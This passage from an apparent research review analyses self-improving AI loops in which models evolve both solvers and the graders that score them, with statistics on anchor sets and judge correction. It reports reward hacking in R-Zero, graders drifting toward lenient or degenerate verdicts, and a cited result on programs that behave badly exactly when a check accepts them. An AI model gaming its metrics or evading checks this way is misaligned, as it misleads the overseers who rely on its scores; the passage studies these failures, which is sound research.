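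In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 was both solver and grader, and both usually started with empty prompts. Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the benchmark's own evaluator replaced the grader, and the loop edited only the solver. The table shows the solver's average test scores over three runs. The last column shows the recovered gain calculated from these scores.

| Benchmark | Validation tasks | Start | Evolving grader | Benchmark's evaluator | Recovered gain |
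|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 6 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 116% |
| τ²-bench | 8 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 157% |
| GDPval | 3 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 63% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 20 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 100% |

This ratio can be unstable. Scores on τ²-bench varied between runs by a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the version with the benchmark's evaluator had scored that much higher, the recovered gain would have fallen from 157% to about 107%.

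Even so, the evolving grader did about as well as the benchmark's evaluator on three of the four benchmarks. This complicates a claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, that the quality of the signal standing in for human judgement sets the exact limit on how far a loop can improve. On τ²-bench and SpreadsheetBench, the benchmark's evaluator gives only a pass or a fail, whereas the grader also writes a critique explaining what went wrong. A less accurate signal may sometimes lead to more improvement because it contains more information.

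To test the grader itself, Gao and colleagues measured how often it gave the better of two outputs the higher score, counting a tie as half. They made some pairs deliberately difficult. In the finance pairs, the worse answer always had more citations, so a grader that counted citations without checking them would prefer the worse one.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Initial grader | Evolved grader |
|---|---|---|---|
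| Finance Agent Benchmark | 78 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| τ²-bench | 25 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| GDPval | 34 | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 95 | 71.9% | 72.8% |

A grader that gave every output the same score would tie on every pair and get 50%, so these graders had not become constant. They could still be lenient, because a grader can rank outputs correctly while giving them all high scores, as GPT-4.1 did with the exam questions. The test therefore doesn't measure the false pass rate.

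### Did DUET need its labels?

On GDPval, Gao and colleagues ran DUET for a fixed 50 rounds and used the final prompts, without any validation labels. The solver scored 53.1, compared with 52.2 when they used labels to choose the checkpoint. The grader's agreement was 74.0%, compared with 78.5% with labels, but the runs with labels had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the difference could be chance. The comparison is a weak test of whether labels help, because they had only three validation tasks for choosing the checkpoint.

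Other safeguards seem to have mattered more. Without a limit on the number of edits, the grader's agreement on the finance pairs averaged 67.2%, slightly below its starting point of 67.9%. It fell to 62.7% when the loop took the training tasks in a fixed order instead of returning to those whose scores had recently changed. Six labelled validation tasks were evidently not enough to prevent these declines.

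The solver's test score still rose in both of these runs, from 92.8 to 95.7 and 95.9, although the grader had become slightly worse at telling good answers from bad. A better solver is therefore poor evidence that the metric has also improved.

### Human examples that steer the tasks

Human-labeled examples can also anchor the task generator. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with R-Few, a loop that trains the weights of both a question writer and a solver. Each prompt to the question writer includes between zero and five human examples, chosen at random. Prompts with no examples let it explore, while the others keep its questions close to the kinds people ask.

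Each prompt contains only a few examples, but they come from a pool of roughly 2,300 or 11,600 items. This pool is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers. The solver also trains on the pool, and its reward gives the human items extra weight.

R-Few extends R-Zero, a loop that uses no human data. The table compares their average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct.

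| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The length and variety of the generated questions stayed stable in R-Few, apparently because of its human examples. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on distinct pairs of words fell from 35 to below 20 during the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but mainly because the questions became much longer, and long questions naturally contain more distinct pairs. Yu and colleagues see this as reward hacking, since longer questions can appear more varied and difficult without requiring deeper reasoning.

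The experiments don't show whether R-Few scored higher because the human examples kept the questions from drifting or because they gave the solver more good data to learn from. To find out, researchers would need to test a version that used the examples for only one of these purposes. Yu and colleagues instead removed three other components, including the question writer's training.

R-Few also does not anchor the answer keys. As in R-Zero, the key to a generated question is the solver's majority answer, so human examples can make the questions more relevant without making the keys more accurate.

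An anchor can also be something without labels. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), it is a frozen copy of the solver from the previous iteration. The loop compares the current solver's answers with the copy's, which gives it a steadier signal. Across two models and thirteen benchmarks, this raised average scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.7 to 2.8 points in general tasks compared with Agent0, an earlier system. A frozen copy can limit how far a loop drifts in one step, but it probably shares the solver's mistakes, so agreement between the two does not show that an answer is right.

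### Why the loops can't be ranked

Four of the studies include a run with much more trusted data, so their recovered gains can be compared, though the comparison may be misleading. The table gives the range that Zhang and colleagues report for Double Ratchet and values calculated with the same formula for the others.

| Loop | Trusted data | What the data are for | Run it is compared with | Recovered gain |
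|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Ratchet | 10 items, plus a held-out anchor | Training and auditing the metric | Same skill loop with ground truth or the best rubric | 88–110% |
| Verify by Doing | None | – | Different search, guided by the benchmark's scores | 68–91% |
| DUET | 3–20 validation tasks | Choosing a checkpoint | Same loop with the benchmark's evaluator | 63–157% |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | About 11,600 items | Steering the tasks and training the solver | Different training method on about 232,000 items | 71–111% |

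The gains in the table can't be ranked because they are measured against different comparisons, so they don't show that DUET's handful of validation tasks can do more than R-Few's thousands of items. Double Ratchet and DUET each compare two versions of one loop, while the other two studies compare different methods. The reference run in Verify by Doing also had access to the test tasks' scores, which makes the study's recovered gain look smaller than it would if the reference run had been tested on new tasks.

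Some loops also had more chance to go wrong than others. Verify by Doing starts afresh on each task, DUET keeps its prompts for up to 50 rounds, and R-Few changes the model's weights. The solvers range from a base model with four billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.8, which is probably a reasonable judge before any further training. GDPval is the only benchmark used in more than one study, and the DUET and Verify by Doing studies used different GDPval tasks and scored them differently.

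Comparisons within a single study are safer, and two of them seem to conflict. Removing the anchor guards ruined Double Ratchet's metric, while removing DUET's validation labels made no clear difference. This may be because the two loops change their metrics differently. Double Ratchet searches for a metric that scores well on a fixed objective, so once the anchor no longer counts, a metric that finds no faults can score best. DUET has no such objective for its grader. Its update agent proposes an edit based on the evidence it has read, and the loop accepts the edit unless it changes too much at once. That rule doesn't favor lenient graders, so DUET needs an anchor less to guard against leniency, although its grader can still get worse.

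## Can a metric be replaced during the search?

A loop that finds a better metric halfway through a search has already ranked its solvers by the old metric's scores. Keeping those scores mixes two standards in one ranking, but discarding them wastes the evaluations that produced them. The loop also needs evidence that the new metric is better, and that evidence can't come from either metric's own scores.

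Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the utility function that defines its goal. It may change that function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current function. Practical systems can rarely prove this. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test on labelled examples.

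### One frozen metric per epoch

The system edits the prompts and code around a language model and leaves the model's weights alone. It keeps an archive of workspaces, each of which contains a solver, a metric and the code they share. When the task is to write papers, for instance, the solver is a writer and the metric is a reviewer. The search runs as follows:

1. The loop freezes a copy of the current metric. This copy scores every solver until the next checkpoint, and the period between replacements is called an epoch.
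2. At each step, the loop either has an agent edit an existing workspace to create a new one, or tests a workspace on one task. It favours workspaces whose descendants have done well, because an edit may pay off only after further edits.
3. The metrics in the new workspaces become challengers. The loop scores them on an anchor set, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions.
4. At the checkpoint, the loop compares the frozen metric with the challengers on the anchor set. The best one takes over, and a tie leaves the current metric in place.
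5. After a replacement, the loop erases every record that depended on the old metric and recalculates the rankings.

Iacob and colleagues call the last step selective erasure because it keeps records that didn't depend on the old metric. Suppose the loop scores two coding agents partly by running tests and partly by asking a code reviewer, and then replaces the reviewer.

| | Tests passed | Patches the old reviewer accepted | Success rate before erasure | Success rate after erasure |
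|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 75% | 60% |
| Coder B | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 65% | 80% |

Coder A led only because the old reviewer rated its patches highly. After the old reviewer's verdicts are erased, coder B leads until the new reviewer scores the patches. The loop keeps the patches, so the new reviewer can do this without either coder redoing its work.

Erasing the old scores clearly affects the rankings. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe a control run that kept the old scores. A new metric barely changed the order of the agents in that run, and the rank correlation between the orders before and after a replacement stayed at 0.90 or higher. When the loop erased the records, the correlation settled well below 1. It is less clear that erasure leads to better metrics. In a comparison on paper reviewing, the final reviewer was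 right on 95.0% of anchor items with erasure and 92.9% without, each with a margin of about ten points.

### Choosing a metric by a cautious estimate

The loop may have tested one challenger on ten anchor items and another on a hundred, so comparing their raw accuracy would favour lucky newcomers. Instead, for a metric with S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the loop calculates the 5th percentile of the distribution

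Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

This distribution shows how plausible each possible accuracy is after the test, assuming all accuracies were equally plausible beforehand. Its 5th percentile is a cautious estimate of the metric's accuracy, because only 5% of the distribution lies below it.

A metric with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 has a 5th percentile of about 0.64. One with 80 out of 100 has a lower raw accuracy, but its 5th percentile is about 0.73, so the better-tested metric ranks higher. The loop also excludes candidates with fewer than five results.

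The 95% confidence applies to a single metric chosen in advance. When the loop picks the highest of many estimates, it is more likely to pick one that chance has inflated.

### What the replacement bound protects

Iacob and colleagues prove that a replacement can lower accuracy on the anchor set by only a limited amount:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

Q is the accuracy a metric would have if the loop ran it on every item in the anchor set, using any item weights the developer has set. The loop usually has only an estimate of Q, such as the 5th percentile. η is the largest error in these estimates among the metrics compared at that checkpoint.

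The proof takes three steps. The new metric's Q is at most η below its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the old metric's, because the loop chose the metric with the highest estimate. The old metric's estimate is at most η below its own Q. The new metric's Q is therefore at most 2η below the old metric's. If every estimate is within three points of the true Q, a replacement can lower Q by at most six points.

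If the loop runs every candidate on every anchor item, η is zero and accuracy on those items can only rise. With N equally weighted items, each replacement then adds at least one correct verdict, so the metric can be replaced at most N times.

η can be large when the estimate is cautious. Suppose the current metric is the one with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 and would be right on 90% of the full set, while the challenger, with 80 out of 100, would be right on 80%. The challenger replaces the current metric, and accuracy falls by ten points. The bound allows this loss because the estimate for the current metric was 26 points too low, which permits a loss of up to 52 points.

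More importantly, Q is calculated only from the anchor items, so the bound doesn't protect against tricks that those items don't include, such as disguised copying in the report-writing example.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that every accepted update in a series can raise the score on a bounded test while lowering the true score. They also prove that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because a candidate program could run the check on itself and then behave badly exactly when the check accepts it. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a real loop goes wrong.

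If every checkpoint uses the same anchor set, the search can gradually overfit to that set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in loops that repeatedly test new versions of a system on one fixed set. Some versions win by luck, which becomes more likely with more rounds, and later versions build on those winners. In the paper's experiment, a language model revised a program that classifies types of forest cover, for 200 rounds at a time. With one common selection rule and an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, 20.7% of the accepted revisions did not improve performance on separate data.

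Their remedy, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject a revision to the search, and it requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs. It accepted far fewer revisions, 3.2 per run instead of 14.3, yet the final programs were about as good as those from the best competing rule. Sun and colleagues tested revisions of a solver, but the same statistical reasoning applies to revisions of a metric. The Red Queen Gödel Machine hides validation results from the agent that edits the workspaces but uses them to decide which workspaces to edit, so it doesn't meet the condition for REUSE's guarantee.

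### Reusing papers that an earlier reviewer accepted

An anchor set made from human work says little about how a metric treats AI-written work. Iacob and colleagues address this with a pool of outputs that the displaced metric had accepted. When a new paper reviewer takes over, the loop collects the AI-written papers that the old one accepted, and from then on it rewards reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

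½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the pool it rejects.

A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0.5, and so does one that rejects everything. To do better, it has to tell papers apart.

The pool changes at each replacement, which weakens the bound. It becomes

Q(new, new pool) ≥ Q(old, old pool) − 2η − δ,

where δ is the largest change in any metric's score that comes from changing the pool. Since the pool has a weight of one quarter, δ can be as high as 0.25.

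Comparing the reviewer that the pool produced with the one from HGM-H can show whether the pool made reviewers less lenient. HGM-H, the study's main baseline, is a version of the Huxley–Gödel Machine that keeps its metric fixed during the search. Both reviewers judged 100 human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted, and 100 papers from each of three AI writers.

| Papers accepted | HGM-H reviewer | Reviewer trained with the pool |
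|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 45% | 32% |
| By the HGM-H writer | 64% | 10% |
| By the first Red Queen writer | 81% | 29% |
| By the second Red Queen writer | 86% | 31% |

The HGM-H reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The reviewer from the pool accepted papers by the two Red Queen writers at about the same rate as human-written papers, and papers by the HGM-H writer at about a third of that rate.

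But equal acceptance rates don't prove equal treatment, because no human experts judged the AI-written papers. If those papers are worse than the human ones, a reviewer that accepts both at the same rate is still lenient toward the AI-written ones.

The pool also seems to have made the reviewer stricter in general. Its accuracy on the human papers was 80%, down from 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same run. The accuracy and acceptance rates imply that the earlier reviewer passed 38 of the 50 accepted papers and 4 of the 50 rejected ones, while the later reviewer passed 31 and 1. Specificity therefore rose from 92% to 98%, but sensitivity fell from 76% to 62%. This may be a good trade if the aim is to give a writer a signal that is hard to game, but it would be a poor one for a conference that wanted to find good papers.

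Both the strict and the more balanced reviewing instructions had appeared early in the search. The pool determined which of them the loop selected, but it did not produce the strict wording.

### Gains that tests or human labels confirm

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with fixed-metric searches on several kinds of work. The evidence behind the results differs a great deal.

| Work | What checked the result | Fixed metric | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
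|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Polyglot | Executable tests, 166 tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Coding, DeepSWE | Executable tests, 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Proof grading | Human grades, 548 proofs | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Paper writing | Four model reviewers, 100 papers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | Three model graders, 20 problems | 3.73 of 7 | 4.33 of 7 |

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the loop added a code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. The gain was three tasks, but the reduction in tokens was more noticeable, as the system overtook the baseline with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer. Asking a reviewer about a patch takes one query, whereas testing a coder on a new task takes many turns of editing.

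DeepSWE has harder tasks from real software repositories. Iacob and colleagues split the tasks by repository, so no codebase appeared in both the search and the final test. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best coder from the Red Queen Gödel Machine solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks, and the best from HGM-H solved 21. At high effort, they solved 24 and 23. The same model in a simple standard harness solved 83.0% at high effort, also about 23 tasks.

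The reviewer probably doesn't explain the DeepSWE gain. Its anchor set contained one correct and one incorrect patch for each task, and the incorrect ones were hard to spot because they passed 91% of the benchmark's tests on average. The loop replaced the reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder, and the reviewer's anchor score rose each time, from 0.03 to 0.12, 0.19 and 0.22. If these scores are the 5th percentiles that the loop uses for selection, even the last is no better than guessing, because three correct verdicts out of six would give about 0.23.

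The reviewers' behaviour during the search supports that reading. Every reviewer between the first and the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests. These were nearly degenerate metrics, and the loop had promoted each one because it scored higher on the anchor set than its predecessor. Only the final reviewer, with an anchor score of 0.48, could usefully tell patches apart, and it took over after the winning coder already existed.

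On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the results were as follows.

| | Earlier reviewers | Final reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing patches accepted | 85% | 19% |
| Passing patches accepted | 89% | 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The final reviewer is a real improvement, but it rejects more than half of the correct patches. The coder's gain may have come from edits to the shared workspace rather than from the better reviewer. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% altered code that both roles use or changed both roles at once. One such patch redesigned the reviewer and also gave the coder new working instructions. A lead of two tasks in a single pair of runs could also be due to chance.

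Proof grading tests the metric itself against human grades. In comparison runs with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, the full system's grader agreed exactly with the human grade on 67.3% of proofs, compared with 58.8% without the pool. Two controls that never replaced the grader guiding the search reached 56.0% and 65.7%. All four figures have margins of about ten points because the proofs cover only 20 problems. The two controls differ from each other by more than the full system differs from the better control, so these runs can't show that replacing the grader helped.

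In a further experiment, on reward design, the tasks changed but people chose the metric. An agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and a fixed program measured how well the trained robot walked. In one version of the search, the loop added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. The program's formula gave more weight to keeping a straight course on the obstacle tasks, but the researchers had set that change in advance. In the final test, the agent had to write rewards that would make the robot jump. This experiment can test whether changing the tasks helps the agent, but it has no learned metric to replace.

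### Gains that other models judged

The largest gain in the table is for paper writing, where there are no tests to run. Each writer wrote 100 full papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones, and four reviewers judged the results. The HGM-H writer had an average acceptance rate of 21.8%. A Red Queen writer found using about as many tokens reached 38.8%, and one found much later in the search reached 40.5%.

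One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, and its training may have biased it towards the writers it evolved with. The result is similar without that reviewer. The average rate across the other three is 25.7% for the HGM-H writer and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer, which is still 1.7 times as high.

A bigger concern is that all four reviewers and the writers ran on GPT-5.5. The reviewers had different instructions, and their acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, but they may still share errors that a writer could exploit. The result shows that the papers became more persuasive to this model, but not that the research improved, since the writers worked from abstracts.

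For proof writing, the choice of graders matters more. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a hand-built pipeline at 4.07. Excluding the grader from its own search, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the hand-built pipeline's 4.08 but still above the HGM-H prover's 3.60. The hand-built pipeline also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of gradings compared with 48.3%.

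### What replacement costs

Each time the loop replaces the metric, it discards evidence and must re-score old outputs. If it could replace the metric after every evaluation, a search of 12,288 evaluations could have to reprocess up to about 75 million records. Iacob and colleagues therefore allow replacement only at checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which limits the total to twice the number of evaluations, or about 24,600 records. The loop also re-scores an old workspace only if the search returns to it.

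This schedule can leave a bad metric in place for a long time. After the checkpoint at 4,096 evaluations, the metric cannot be replaced until the one at 8,192.

The savings on Polyglot didn't carry over to DeepSWE, where the system used 587 million tokens to find its best coder, compared with 429 million for HGM-H. Evaluating agents accounts for most of the cost, so a cheaper model can help. In a test on paper reviewing, Iacob and colleagues used GPT-5.5 only to edit the workspaces and Nemotron 3 Ultra to do the reviewing. This cut the cost by a factor of about 13, and the final reviewer was nearly as accurate.

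Metric drift also makes scores from different epochs incomparable. For tasks with their own tests or labels, such as coding or proof grading, the loop can still identify one overall winner. For writing papers and proofs, it can identify only the best solver of each epoch, and someone must then use a fixed judge to compare those solvers. Re-scoring a frozen set of old outputs would at least show how much stricter each new metric is.

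Keeping one metric throughout the search makes the scores comparable but doesn't make them informative. In a control run with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It had judged 78% of the anchor items correctly, so it didn't give every paper the same verdict at the start, but it came to do so for the papers this writer produced.

At a minimum, the method needs labels for a related task, such as reviewed papers for a writer or graded proofs for a prover. Lin and colleagues adapted it to work without labels, but that version did little or no better than a search that evolved only the solver.

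Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets metrics drift, and that even a good one limits them to the distinctions its labels already contain. They suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, as the pool does. These objectives give the metric more room to improve, but each one that changes between epochs adds its own drift to the bound, which weakens the guarantee.

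## How many reference examples are enough?

About 30 bad examples are enough to show that a metric's false pass rate is probably below 10%, if the metric rejects all of them and the loop didn't use them to choose the metric. Double Ratchet's anchor set has only ten items in total. A small set can still expose a metric that passes everything, but it can't distinguish a good metric from a mediocre one.

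### What a perfect result on a few items shows

Suppose a metric's true false pass rate is f, and a developer tests it on n independent bad outputs. The chance that it rejects all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the false pass rate is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Bad items, all rejected | 95% upper limit on the false pass rate |
|---|---|
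| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A metric that passes 45% of bad outputs will still reject all five bad items in a reference set about one time in 20. A perfect result on five bad items therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 45% on the share of bad outputs the metric passes. With 30 bad items, the limit is about 10% if the metric rejects them all and about 15% if it passes one.

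Only bad items help with this estimate. If 90% of a solver's outputs are good, a developer has to label about 300 random outputs to find 30 bad ones. The bad items also need to have different faults. Thirty reports that all copy from web pages reveal almost nothing about how the metric treats invented trial results.

### Choosing the best of many metrics

The upper limit applies to one metric chosen in advance, but a loop usually tries many and keeps the best. On an anchor set of five good and five bad items, a metric that passes every good item and rejects each bad one half the time scores ten out of ten with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Among 100 independent candidates like this, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or 96%. The loop would then adopt a metric that passes half of all bad outputs.

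More bad items reduce this risk quickly.

| Bad items | Chance of a perfect score, one candidate | Chance that at least one of 100 gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 96% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9% |
| 20 | 1 in about a million | 0.01% |

Candidate metrics are rarely independent. A hundred revisions of one judge prompt will share many mistakes, so it is less likely that one of them passes by luck than if the 100 metrics were unrelated. A cautious developer can allow for the search by dividing the 5% in the formula by the number of candidates. To show that the false pass rate is below 10%, a single metric then has to reject 29 bad items, the best of 100 has to reject 73, and the best of 1,000 has to reject 94. The requirement grows slowly, but the correction is valid only if the loop writes all its candidates before it tests any of them.

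### Why a held-out anchor wears out

In a self-improving loop, each new candidate depends on how earlier ones scored, so candidates can overfit the examples used for scoring. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes, then used half for training and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Because the labels were random, the classifier's true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on the held-out half.

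The analyst had used the held-out data only to confirm individual attributes. A loop makes the same mistake if it keeps the detectors that agree with an anchor set, combines them, and reports the combined metric's agreement with that same set.

Scores can leak the labels even if the loop never reads the labels themselves. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competition leaderboards. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. Each of these submissions matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 hidden labels and 100 random submissions, the combined answer would match about 70% of the labels but do no better than guessing on new items. The inflation grows roughly with the square root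 of the number of submissions.

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so a participant can't learn from small fluctuations. The worst-case error then grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a follow-up from the same year, shows that this protection weakens if one participant holds several accounts, because the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Several searches that share an anchor set and exchange results would presumably have the same effect.

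Reusing reference examples doesn't always do much harm. Blum and Hardt recalculated the scores from a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions and 3,600 labels behind the public leaderboard. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. One explanation they offer is that people who check only whether a submission clearly beats their last one are already behaving like the Ladder. An automated loop that responds to every small change in score does not behave this way.

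Dwork and colleagues propose a more general safeguard called Thresholdout. It compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out labels. If they differ, it returns the held-out score plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

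These methods need far more labels than most anchor sets contain. Thresholdout's theorem requires more than a million held-out examples for 100 queries, an error of at most ten points and a budget of one. The theorem's conditions are very conservative, and the experiment worked with 10,000 examples, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a set of 30. With so few labels, it is safer to consult the held-out anchor rarely and, as in REUSE, to return only an accept or reject decision to the loop. Once a result has led to a change in the metric, the developer should treat those items as training data and label new ones for the next audit.

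### Using labels to correct a judge's scores

Labels can also correct the pass rate that a biased judge reports. If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the relation between the reported pass rate and the true share of good outputs can be reversed:

estimated share good = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The working metric described earlier has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 80%. When its pass rate is 54%, the formula gives (0.54 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.69, or about 50%, which is the true share. The denominator is Youden's index. For a metric that passes everything, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so no correction can recover the true share.

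The developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from labelled examples, and the corrected figure is only as precise as those estimates. If 90 of the 100 labelled outputs are good and ten are bad, the corrected figure of 50% has a margin of roughly 20 points in either direction, however many outputs the judge scores. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only ten bad examples. With 50 of each, the margin would be about half as large.

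*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing the labels. For an accurate judge, the best ratio of bad to good items is approximately

(1 ÷ reported pass rate − 1) × √(false pass rate ÷ share of good outputs rejected).

The developer can label about ten items of each kind, estimate the error rates, and use the rule to divide the remaining labels. In one of the paper's examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and it gives a pass rate of 30%. Getting an interval less than ten points wide then takes about 200 labels, split evenly between the two kinds.

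Estimating a win rate directly from human labels is sometimes more precise than using those labels to correct a judge. The paper found this for all seven judges it tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

### When the judge's errors depend on the solver

The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But a new solver can change those too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports that Mistral Large, used as a judge, had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions, but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers.

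| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's |
|---|---|
| True difference | +5 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −13 points |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33 points |
| Corrected with separate labels for each model | +15 points |

The correction with shared error rates made the result worse, and its 95% interval, from −49 to −19, wrongly ruled out any advantage for Gemma. If the two models had been successive versions of a solver, a developer who reused the old labels would have mistaken a real improvement for a large decline. The same kind of error could just as easily make a decline look like an improvement.

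The estimate in the last row uses a variant of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The basic method takes the judge's pass rate on many unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between the true labels and the judge's verdicts on a labelled sample. If the judge passes 54% of 10,000 reports, and on 100 labelled reports it passes 54 while people pass 50, the estimate is 54% − 4%, or 50%. The labelled reports have to be a random sample of the outputs the developer wants to assess. In a loop, those are the current solver's outputs. Even with such a sample, the method put Gemma's lead at 15 points instead of five, because the judge was poor on Gemma's answers.

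A judge's accuracy can also vary between kinds of output from the same solver. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore offers a version of its correction that estimates error rates separately for each group of outputs, which means each group needs its own labels.

Labels are needed to tell whether a judge's preference, such as one for long answers, is a mistake, so trying to save labels by simply removing the preference can make the judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on machine-written summaries, and the score for selecting the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. People also tended to rate the longer summaries higher, so the correction removed useful information.

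### How many labels can a judge save?

At most half, if the judge is no more accurate than the solver. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for pass-or-fail scoring. They consider every method that gives an unbiased estimate of a model's true score from a random sample of labels and any number of judge verdicts. Compared with using the labels alone, the best such method is worth multiplying the number of labels by at most

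1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They then show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the solver succeeds. The multiplier is then at most two. Where a developer would need 200 labels without a judge, the judge can reduce that to 100 but no further, however many outputs it scores.

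When 90% of outputs are good, the working metric agrees with 88% of the labels, but its squared correlation with them is only 0.29, so 100 labels plus the metric are as informative as about 141 labels alone. When half the outputs are bad, that figure rises to about 192. A metric that passes everything saves no labels in either case.

A judge that agrees closely with the reference labels can still rank solvers wrongly. If it agrees with the labels 85% of the time, it can overstate one solver's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further information about its errors, a developer can trust its ranking only if the solvers differ by more than 30 points, and successive versions of a solver seldom differ that much.

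The limit has exceptions. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the solver, the multiplier can reach four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two for all six models tested on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. Dorner and colleagues also found that using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped only slightly.

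A loop that uses a strong judge to evaluate a weak solver can therefore save many labels at first. The savings shrink as the solver's ability approaches the judge's.

### Agreement with people levels off at about 80 labels

Building a metric also takes labels. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how a metric's agreement with human ratings changes as the number of labels grows. Their system has a language model write candidate criteria and rubrics for a task, and adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics. It scores the labelled outputs with up to 30 candidates, then uses regression to select and weight the five that best predict the human ratings.

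The experiments used training sets of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 labelled examples on three tasks, and went up to 640 on two of them. Agreement stopped improving at about 80 examples on all three. It was lower with fewer than 80 mostly because a regression fitted to so few examples is unstable.

But the agreement levelled off while it was still low. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the metric and the human ratings put the outputs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The judge in these tests was Qwen3-32B.

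| Task | Judge with the original rating instructions | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
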